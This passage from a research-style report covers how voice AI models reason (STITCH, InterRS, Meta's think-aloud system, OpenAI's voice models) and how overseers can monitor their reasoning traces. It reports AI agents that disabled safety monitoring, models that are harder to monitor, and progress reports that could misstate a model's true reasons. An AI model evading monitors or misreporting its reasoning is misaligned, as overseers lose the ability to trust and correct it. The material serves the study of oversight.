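Both parts of that claim need qualifying. The delay on the science questions fell from 49 tokens to 12, or from about 4 seconds to 1 at Moshi's pace. On the maths problems, where reasoning matters most, it fell by only 36%, from about 6 seconds to 4. Accuracy didn't fall during this final round of training, but it had fallen earlier. On easy science, the model that waited for the end of the question scored 77.7%, while the one that started reasoning sooner scored 62.8% and recovered only to 65.4% after the final round. That round also saved time by shortening the traces, which leaves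 less reasoning to read.

### Reasoning while earlier audio plays

A model can produce speech faster than a listener can hear it, and STITCH uses the time left over. Chiang and colleagues built it from GLM-4-Voice and gave a worked example of the timing:

- A block of 26 speech tokens lasts about 2 seconds when played.
- On their hardware, the model writes about 80 tokens a second, or 160 tokens in those 2 seconds.
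- The next stretch of speech needs 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens, or 39 in all.
- That leaves 160 − 39 = 121 tokens for reasoning that nobody hears.

STITCH uses a conservative 100 tokens for each reasoning block. One version, STITCH-R, writes a block of reasoning before it speaks. The other, STITCH-S, speaks first and reasons while its opening words play, which is possible because those words usually just restate the question.

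The table compares both with a model that doesn't reason and one that finishes reasoning before it speaks. The waits are calculated from the average trace length on GSM8K at 80 tokens a second. They exclude the time needed to process the question and synthesise sound.

| Model | Wait before speech | Accuracy, five maths sets | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.5 seconds | 63.0% | 35.7% |
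| All reasoning first | 5.0 seconds | 79.1% | 64.9% |
| STITCH-R | 1.7 seconds | 78.7% | 58.7% |
| STITCH-S | 0.5 seconds | 78.0% | 56.7% |

On the easier sets, reasoning while speech plays barely lowers scores. On GSM8K, the hardest of the five, STITCH-S scores about eight points lower, presumably because it sometimes has to say part of its answer before it has done enough reasoning.

The hidden text seems to affect the answers. STITCH-R's accuracy generally rose when Chiang and colleagues replaced its reasoning with text from stronger models, and fell when they used text from a very small model. They also found that only about 5% of the GSM8K responses included a result in the spoken words before any reasoning block had calculated it.

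But the design ties the length of the reasoning trace to the length of the spoken answer. The researchers removed every training example in which the reasoning would have taken longer than the speech, and the model learned to complete its reasoning before the speech ended. This makes the design poorly suited to questions that have a short answer but need a long derivation.

A team at Huawei made the link between the two explicit. Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-while-speaking*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model called InterRS on responses with about four times as much thinking as speech, in which each spoken piece sums up the thought before it. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers, another for fluent speech and a third for thoughts of the right length. If *L* is the number of words in a thought and *T* is the target, the third reward is

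*r* = 1 − ((*L* − *T*) / (*T*/2))²

with a minimum of 0. With a target of 40 words, a 40-word thought earns 1, a 50-word thought earns 0.75 and a 60-word thought earns nothing. The model averaged 49.3% on four sets of logic and maths questions, compared with 51.1% for a model that finished thinking before it spoke and 36.9% for one trained to give a brief spoken explanation.

In a separate test on maths, the length reward shortened the total reasoning by nearly a fifth and left accuracy unchanged. Du and colleagues consider this more efficient, and they may well be right, but the reward sets the same target length for a thought that needs 80 words as for one that needs 20.

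### Reasoning in sentences fit to be spoken

A simpler solution would be for the model to reason in ordinary spoken sentences, so that the user could listen to the reasoning as it happened. Woo and colleagues tested how well a model reasons when developers push it towards speakable wording. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a text model, and measured its accuracy on GSM8K and on SciBench, a set of university science problems:

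| Version | GSM8K | SciBench | Average words per GSM8K response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 92.7% | 50.7% | 154 |
| Instructions to be easy to follow by ear | 87.6% | 45.1% | 87 |
| Fine-tuning on speakable answers | 68.7% | 22.0% | 45 |
| Ordinary reasoning, reworded by a second model | 92.7% | 47.3% | 44 |

The ordinary reasoning was full of equations and symbols that a voice can't read out naturally. Fine-tuning removed them but also made the model much worse at solving problems. In the last row, the model can reason in any form, and a smaller model, the verbaliser, turns the result into speech a piece at a time. This keeps nearly all the accuracy and reduces the typical wait from 8.1 seconds to 2.7.

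The experiment changed both the style and the length of the model's reasoning, so its result doesn't establish that spoken language is a bad medium for reasoning. The fine-tuned model used less than a third as many words as the original, which gave it far fewer steps to reason in. That alone could explain the drop, for the reason Wei gave about answers that come before their working. The speakable answers also differed from people's speech in the ways that matter most here. The instructions for writing them asked for concise summaries that kept the logic of the finished solution, which left no room for hesitations or abandoned attempts. A model that talked through a problem at length, as the participants in the Game of 24 experiment did, might do much better, but Woo and colleagues didn't test one.

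Their result explains why developers separate reasoning from speech. A single text that has to be both sound reasoning and easy to listen to will be worse at one of them. With a verbaliser, the trace can take whatever form works best for reasoning, because the user hears the verbaliser's version instead.

### Meta's system for thinking aloud

Ao, Peng and colleagues at Meta took the separation further in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (September 2026). They borrowed the term "thinking aloud" from psychology but use it for short progress reports that fill the silence. They write that the reports "are not intended to expose the full chain of thought".

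The system has three main parts. A thinker with 7 billion parameters writes an ordinary text trace. A think-aloud module with 0.5 billion parameters writes the reports, working from the thinker's internal activity instead of reading the trace as text. A talker speaks the reports and then the thinker's answer.

When the user finishes a question, the thinker immediately writes a special token that triggers the first report. At this point the module has only the question, so the report usually restates the question. The thinker then reasons in the background and writes the same token whenever it reaches an intermediate conclusion, which can trigger another report.

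Speech and reasoning rarely finish at the same time, so the system uses rules to coordinate them. If a report ends while the thinker is still working, the system requests a new one based on the latest completed paragraph of the trace. If the thinker finishes first, the system cancels any waiting reports, lets the current report finish and adds it to the trace, so the final answer can follow on from what the user has heard.

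One published example is a problem about a pond with 7 goldfish and 12 catfish. Cats eat some of the fish and 15 are left. The thinker adds 7 and 12, subtracts 15 and gets 4. It then writes "Wait, but let me double-check", repeats the subtraction, and considers whether the question contains a trick. The user hears one report, which restates the problem, and then the answer, but neither of the two checks. The thinker had marked two more points for reports, but it finished reasoning before the first report ended, so the system cancelled them.

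The way the researchers made the training data also limits what a report can reveal. They had DeepSeek-R1 write a report for each chosen point in a trace, based only on the reasoning up to that point. They asked for reports that sounded like half-formed thoughts, but they also gave DeepSeek-R1 the final answer and told it not to contradict that answer. If the librarian's assistant had favoured Wednesday for a while before choosing Monday, a report that said so would have broken the instructions. As a result, the reports sound like someone thinking aloud but omit the changes of mind that make a real recording informative.

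The system does what Meta wanted from it:

| System | Silence while reasoning | Extra wait for reports to finish | Accuracy on spoken maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without reasoning | – | – | 74.5% |
| Reasons in silence, then speaks | 12.82 seconds | – | 88.5% |
| Reports without the coordinating rules | 1.03 seconds | 19.92 seconds | 87.6% |
| Full system | 0.36 seconds | 4.34 seconds | 87.6% |

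Almost all the silence disappears, and accuracy falls by about one point, or by two on multi-step problems. The user waits a little longer for the answer because a report is often still playing when the answer is ready. In 50 test cases, each judged by three people, listeners preferred the full system to the silent one 85% of the time. Ao and colleagues didn't compare it with a system that just says "Let me think" at intervals, so it isn't clear how much the content of the reports contributed to this preference.

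They also didn't measure how accurately the reports describe the trace, and a second example suggests that the accuracy could vary. Julia's boat takes on 2 litres of water for every 10 feet she rows. She rows 20 feet in 16 seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. The first report says that she "got stuck", which isn't in the question. Meanwhile, the thinker treats "64 seconds" as a mistake for 64 feet, and a later report says so. After the user objects, the model calculates that she has 80 feet to row and takes on 16 litres.

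In this case, a spoken report exposed a serious error in time to correct it. But the example only illustrates a possible future use. The system can't yet handle an interruption, and the researchers didn't test how often its reports reveal a mistake.

### What commercial voice models disclose

OpenAI has released two kinds of voice model in 2026, which differ in where the reasoning happens. GPT-Realtime-2, released in May, does its reasoning within the voice model itself. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes five levels of reasoning effort, with "low" as the default. The model can say short phrases such as "let me check that" before it answers, and can tell the user when it is looking something up. The announcement doesn't specify whether the reasoning is text or whether developers can read it.

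Microsoft, which also offers the model, says in its documentation that each piece of output carries one of two labels, "commentary" for the opening phrases or "final_answer" for the answer. The reasoning that comes between them has no label. If the user interrupts during this reasoning, the model discards its chain of thought and starts again, and Microsoft doesn't mention any way to recover the discarded text.

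According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live*, GPT-Live, which the company launched in July for its ChatGPT app, passes questions that need deeper reasoning to a frontier model, initially GPT-5.5, and can keep talking while that model works. *One model talks another one thinks*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, contrasts GPT-Live with the app's previous voice mode, in which a single model listened, reasoned and spoke in turn. GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time. Since September, other companies have been able to build GPT-Live-1 into their own products, and OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* says that it can delegate to whatever models and tools they pair it with. A newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, became available to developers on 19 November, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

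This arrangement is more like the old chain of programs than it looks. For a hard question, the background model writes any reasoning trace, and a company that can read that model's reasoning in a typed chat should be able to read it here. The voice model still determines which questions are hard enough to pass on, and if it answers the librarian directly, there may be no written reasoning.

Google and ByteDance have chosen other designs. 吕 reports that Google's Gemini Live used a single model for text, sound, images and video, while ByteDance's Doubao used one built specially for speech. 吕 doesn't say where either does its reasoning. Google has since released Gemini 3.8 Live. *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* (Wheatley, 2026) describes it as a speech model that can reason during a conversation.

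### Whether voice models will go on reasoning in text

Shih and colleagues compared reasoning in text and in speech by training Moshi on the same kind of maths traces in both forms. It got 17.5% of the GSM8K problems right with text and 17.2% with speech, compared with 3.5% when they trained it to answer without reasoning. Spoken reasoning needed about three times as many tokens. Developers have little reason to choose it if it is much longer and no more accurate.

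Learning to predict sound also seems to interfere with a model's other learning. When Udandarao and colleagues trained their model on mixed text and speech but had it predict only the text, its score on spoken questions rose from 42.4% to 51.8%. A model trained this way can take speech as input but needs a separate component to produce it. Reasoning in text also lets a company replace the background model with a better one without changing the voice.

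The main reason to expect text to shrink is delay. Moshi's final round of training favoured shorter traces, InterRS loses reward when a thought runs over its target, and OpenAI sets GPT-Realtime-2's reasoning effort to "low" by default. None of this removes the trace, but constant pressure to be brief may make it resemble the clipped notes that OpenAI's agents wrote. The comparison between text and speech gives some support to both sides, since text did only slightly better and speech didn't leave the user in silence. That evidence is weak, because it comes from one small model that solved fewer than one problem in five. The spoken traces were also synthesised from written ones, and Moshi normally generates its words as text before producing them as speech, so the spoken reasoning probably still involved text.

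Hiding the delay may relieve some of the pressure to shorten written reasoning. In Meta's system, a thinker that ran four times as fast left only 0.03 seconds of silence, with no need to shorten the trace. If a voice model can keep talking to the user while another model works, the second model can write at any length. Written reasoning therefore seems likely to remain in use for difficult problems. It is more likely to disappear from ordinary exchanges, which a fast voice model can answer at once and which probably make up most of what people say to it.

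Giving a model a voice also hasn't made its reasoning more like speech. Three teams trained voice models to reason using text that other models had written, and none used recordings of people working through a problem. Ao and colleagues took their reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, and Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4o write many of theirs. Shih and colleagues started with traces that an OpenAI model had helped write, then had another language model reword them for speech.

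## What people and monitors can check when a model speaks

A company that keeps the written reasoning behind a spoken answer needs to know whether people can still read it. In November 2026, Davies and Bearman proposed a standard score for this. A language model rates each reasoning trace from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and researchers check its ratings against people's. They recommend that developers report the average score for several types of task, counting only traces from tasks that the model being tested solved.

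An earlier version of the proposal, from July, measured how much of a trace was in human language. That measure could overrate clipped traces. During the Hugging Face incident, an OpenAI agent wrote "Could be risky. Yet goal solution". This would probably have scored well because every word is English, but a reader has to guess what the second sentence means. The current score measures only legibility, so a clearly written mistake can get a 4.

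### What the companies publish

Davies and Bearman also compared what the three leading developers had disclosed by mid-October:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Its own measures | Its own measures | A score in line with the proposed one |
| Faithfulness | A score for "unfaithful thinking" from an automated audit | Its own tests, with GPT-6 Astra less faithful in some scenarios | Nothing systematic in its safety reports |
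| How much the trace helps a monitor | Results with and without the trace on a test of hidden sabotage | Results for actions alone, the trace alone and everything together | Results for actions alone, the trace alone and both |
| The model's ability to reshape its trace | Slightly higher in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview | Substantially higher in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol | No higher in Gemini 4 Argon than in Gemini 3.1 Pro, allowing for length |

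These results are hard to compare. In the last row, each company measures a new model against one of its own older models, so readers can't tell from "slightly" and "substantially" which new model has the most control. The companies also use different tasks and definitions, and run most of the tests privately.

Outsiders would need the raw traces to repeat the tests. Companies have reasons to withhold them, since competitors could train on them and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers.

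Nearly all of these measures depend on a written trace. A voice model that answers without writing one can't get a legibility score.

### Useful but fragile

The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, argues that written traces are worth protecting. A model needs its trace as working memory on a hard problem, so a plan to cheat will often appear there. The paper calls this advantage fragile, since rewarding right answers does not train a model to keep its trace readable, and penalizing bad thoughts may teach it to hide them. New designs might also let models reason without writing.

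OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (Guan et al.) measured how easily models' reasoning traces can be monitored. Most leading models were reasonably easy to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did little to make them harder to monitor. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor than shorter ones. A developer could replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer and get similar ability and better monitoring, but this would use more compute.

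GPT-6 Astra has since weakened the reassurance. OpenAI reports that the model is harder to monitor and can do a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without any trace. Press reports attributed this to a looped design, which lets a model reason more internally before it writes a word, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed that.

For voice, the finding that longer traces are easier to monitor may matter more. GPT-Realtime-2 reasons at low effort by default, and some researchers have trained voice models to keep their traces short. If the finding holds for voice models too, those choices make monitoring harder even when every remaining word is legible.

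### The trace, the progress report and the audio

An overseer of a voice model may get the full text trace, a spoken progress report like those in Meta's think-aloud system, or only the audio of the answer.

| | What an overseer can check | What training tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Full text trace | Each step, any options the model dropped, and whether the steps support the answer | Right answers, and often brevity |
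| Spoken progress report | Whether it fits the question and the answer, and whether it fits the trace if the company kept one | Natural speech, little silence, and agreement with the answer |
| Audio alone | The claims in the answer, and how the voice delivers them | Right answers, speed, and speech that people like |

Even an overseer with the full trace may rely on someone else's account of it. When OpenAI described agents that had disabled its safety monitoring, it printed "plain-language interpretations" next to some of the agents' words. These help readers, who can still check them against the original, but someone who hears a progress report usually has no original to check.

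Rewarding a model for pleasant speech could make the reasons it gives aloud differ from its real ones. No experiment appears to have tested this, so it is an inference. Suppose the librarian's assistant chooses Monday because the mayor likes Mondays. Listeners would probably prefer "I'm checking which day is quietest" to "I'm going with the mayor's favourite". If the developer rewards reports that listeners rate highly and never compares them with the trace, training will favour the first report even though it is false.

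How far the damage would spread depends on whether the same model writes both the reports and the trace. When a separate module writes the reports, as in Meta's system, rewarding them needn't change the trace, and a monitor could compare the two. If a single model writes both, a habit it learns from that reward might also appear in its trace, much as the creature metaphors OpenAI rewarded spread beyond the personality the reward was meant for.

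An overseer who has only the audio can still ask the model why it chose Monday. Guan and colleagues found that follow-up questions improved monitoring, but their monitor also read the model's reasoning about the follow-up. The overseer would hear only a second spoken answer, which the model could make up after choosing Monday.

### Traces about sounds that aren't there

A voice model's trace can also be wrong about the audio the model received. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, two open models that take recordings as input and reason about them in text. The questions included which animal was making a noise and what emotion a speaker was showing.

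The researchers first changed the recordings:

- *Noise*: Both models held up until the noise was as loud as the recording, then got much worse.
- *Gaps*: Both coped when silence replaced up to about 60% of a recording, and failed beyond that.
- *A misleading voice*: The team added a voice that repeated a wrong answer. Audio Flamingo's accuracy on animal sounds fell from about 75% to about 25%, although the animal was still audible.

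When the recording was silent, Audio Flamingo often still described sounds. A judge model compared these traces with the originals on a scale from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning), and they averaged 3.65 on one set of questions. Qwen more often wrote that it could hear nothing, and its traces averaged 2.35 on animal sounds. But it did only slightly better than Audio Flamingo on the set where Audio Flamingo scored 3.65, averaging 3.39. Some of the similarity may come from the wording of the questions, which stayed the same.

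The team then kept the recordings unchanged and edited the traces before the models answered. Cutting off the end of a trace, adding mistakes to it or replacing its words with dummy text often changed the answer, but paraphrasing it rarely did. The answers therefore seem to depend on what the traces mean rather than on a code hidden in their wording.

A model's reasoning trace can help predict its answer but still misdescribe the recording. For example, if a recording contains no bark, but the trace mentions one and the model answers "dog", a monitor that reads only text will find nothing wrong. Someone has to listen to the recording to find the error.

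### What disappears with the text

If a model doesn't write its reasoning, someone with access to its internal activity may still detect parts of that reasoning. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared written reasoning with latent reasoning, in which a short series of internal states replaces the words. They trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to reason in each way.

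Researchers added a remark such as "I think the answer is 1020" to each question and trained the models to rely on it. The remark always contained the correct answer, so a monitor had to identify the cases in which the model would have answered differently without it. Looking for wrong answers wouldn't reveal those cases.

The table gives the average AUROC (0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect) for monitors the researchers trained on labelled examples. The last three rows are for one of the two latent designs they tested.

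| What the monitor reads | Maths | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written trace and answer | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Latent model's answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Latent states translated into words | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Latent model's internal activity at the answer | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The written trace helped with maths because its last step disagreed with the answer 79% of the time when the hint had changed that answer, compared with 4% otherwise. It helped much less on everyday questions, such as which place best fits a description, because the model could easily write a plausible reason for the hinted option. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the task and access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the model wrote its reasoning.

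Text is still useful. An ordinary language model with no training for the job scored about 0.88 by reading the written maths traces. The monitors of internal activity needed many examples in which the researchers already knew whether the hint had mattered. They were also less reliable on unfamiliar material. On a new set of everyday questions, their scores fell from 0.91 to 0.74 for one latent design and from 0.78 to 0.53, close to guessing, for the other.

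Someone reading a trace can notice a problem that nobody thought to look for, but this kind of monitor detects only what its developers trained it to find. Someone who has only the audio can't read the trace or use the monitor. The experiment tested one small model and one behaviour that the researchers had trained into it, so a larger voice model might be easier or harder to monitor internally.

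### Right answers with invalid steps

A readable trace that ends in the right answer may still contain invalid steps. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, studied this with school maths problems generated by a program that records which quantities each step should use, so they could check every step automatically. They trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, only on valid solutions to problems with up to 15 operations.

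| Operations in the problem | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 31.6% |

On the hardest problems, just over half of these invalid traces had no errors in form or arithmetic. Nearly all of those used the wrong quantity somewhere. In one sample problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the gut). To count a manatee's organs, a solver should add the glands and the ilea. Adding the manatees and the ilea gives the same total, so someone who heard the model say "21 plus 18" would have no reason to object.

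The team also scrambled the opening steps in another model's training solutions. With the lightest scrambling, that model answered about as accurately as the one trained on clean solutions, even though none of its traces was valid. Puduppully and colleagues note that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the network, and current models are much larger. But the invalid traces became more common as problems got harder than the training examples. Overseers are least able to check answers another way when problems are hard and unfamiliar.

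### Flaws that readers miss

People overlook many flaws even when they can read the whole trace. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one trace each, in which a model judged whether something in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted an error in most of the traces.

Readers reported an error in 69% of the traces with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, and only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in about 16% of the sound traces, so some of the 39% were probably guesses. Models given the same task also missed omissions more often than other errors. This is discouraging for spoken progress reports, which are summaries and leave out most of the reasoning.

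When a reasoning trace used confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious", the odds that a reader reported an error were about 40% lower than with neutral wording. Readers' trust in the model hardly changed, so asking them how much they trusted it wouldn't have revealed that they were checking it less. The traces concerned moral questions, where readers may disagree about what counts as an error, and the effect could be smaller in maths.

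### Listening and reading

Park's participants could reread a trace, but listeners usually hear an argument once, and hearing it may also change how they think about it. *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought* (Geipel and Keysar, 2022) reports five experiments with 1,243 people. Most of the problems had a tempting wrong answer. For example, many people say that a runner who passes the person in second place is now first, but the runner is now second.

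| Task | Correct after listening | Correct after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a false assumption, as in "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" | 43% | 53% |
| Riddles, first experiment in English | 25% | 35% |
| Riddles, second experiment in English | 37% | 54% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows from two premises | 54% | 60% |

In the remaining experiment, with Chinese speakers in Beijing, listening also reduced accuracy more on tricky problems than on straightforward ones. In the English experiments that included straightforward questions for comparison, listeners and readers answered those questions about equally well, so the listeners had evidently understood what they heard.

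Being able to reread accounts for some of readers' advantage over listeners, but apparently not all of it. Geipel and Keysar tested this by showing some people the riddles one phrase at a time, with no way to go back. These readers got 47% right, compared with 37% for listeners and 54% for people who saw the whole text. Geipel and Keysar suggest that people also associate speech with casual settings and writing with formal ones, and think accordingly, but none of the experiments tested that explanation directly.

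The task with premises and conclusions is the closest to an overseer's work. Every argument in it was either valid with an unbelievable conclusion or invalid with a believable one. Guessing would get 50%, so listeners did only slightly better than chance when logic and belief conflicted. But the gap between 54% and 60% is small, and one of the two statistical tests narrowly missed significance. The participants in these experiments were also not checking a model's reasoning, and a trained reviewer who expects mistakes might be less affected.

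### How a voice changes the impression

People can also seem more intelligent when we hear them than when we read their words. For *The Sound of Intellect* (2015), Schroeder and Epley recorded 18 business students explaining why an employer should hire them. Museum visitors then watched, heard or read one of these pitches and rated the candidate's intellect from −5 to 5, with 0 for an average candidate. Ratings averaged 0.9 among listeners and −0.7 among readers of the same words. Adding video to the voice made almost no difference. In a later experiment, 39 professional recruiters showed the same preference for candidates they heard.

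In another of the paper's experiments, actors read out pitches that the students had written, and listeners again rated the students' intellect higher than readers did, at about 2.3 compared with 1.4. The actors' voices contained no evidence about how the students had thought, so the higher ratings came from the delivery. This casts doubt on the paper's claim that a voice reveals a thoughtful mind, at least as a general account.

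A synthetic voice is like an actor's, because its intonation needn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Schroeder and Epley tested only human voices, so the size of the effect for synthetic ones is unclear. If it is similar, training a voice on listeners' ratings will partly reward intonation, and listeners may give weak arguments too much credit.

### What a transcript leaves out

These results give reviewers good reasons to read a transcript before they listen. Reading seems to encourage analysis, lets reviewers go back over a step, and removes the advantage a lively voice gives a speaker. But a transcript keeps any confident wording, which misled Park's readers.

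A transcript also loses the speaker's tone, so the words "Monday's fine" don't show whether the speaker sounded keen or resigned. Schroeder and Epley removed filler words from their transcripts to make them easier to read, and most speech recognisers do the same by default. With a human speaker, this can remove evidence of how well they know an answer. Listeners in Brennan and Williams's experiment used pauses and rising tones to judge this.

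The loss is harder to assess with a model. A pause before "Monday" might mean that the model was still reasoning, the network was slow, or the developer had trained the voice to sound natural. A reviewer with a timestamped trace could often tell which, but for a reviewer with only the recording, the pause is as likely to mislead as to inform.

Most voice models write their words before they speak them, so a company can save that text as the transcript instead of using a speech recogniser, which might drop a short "no". The saved text doesn't include the user's tone or the sounds in the room. When an answer depends on those, as it did for Mousavi's models, the reviewer needs a recording of the audio input as well as the text of the answer.
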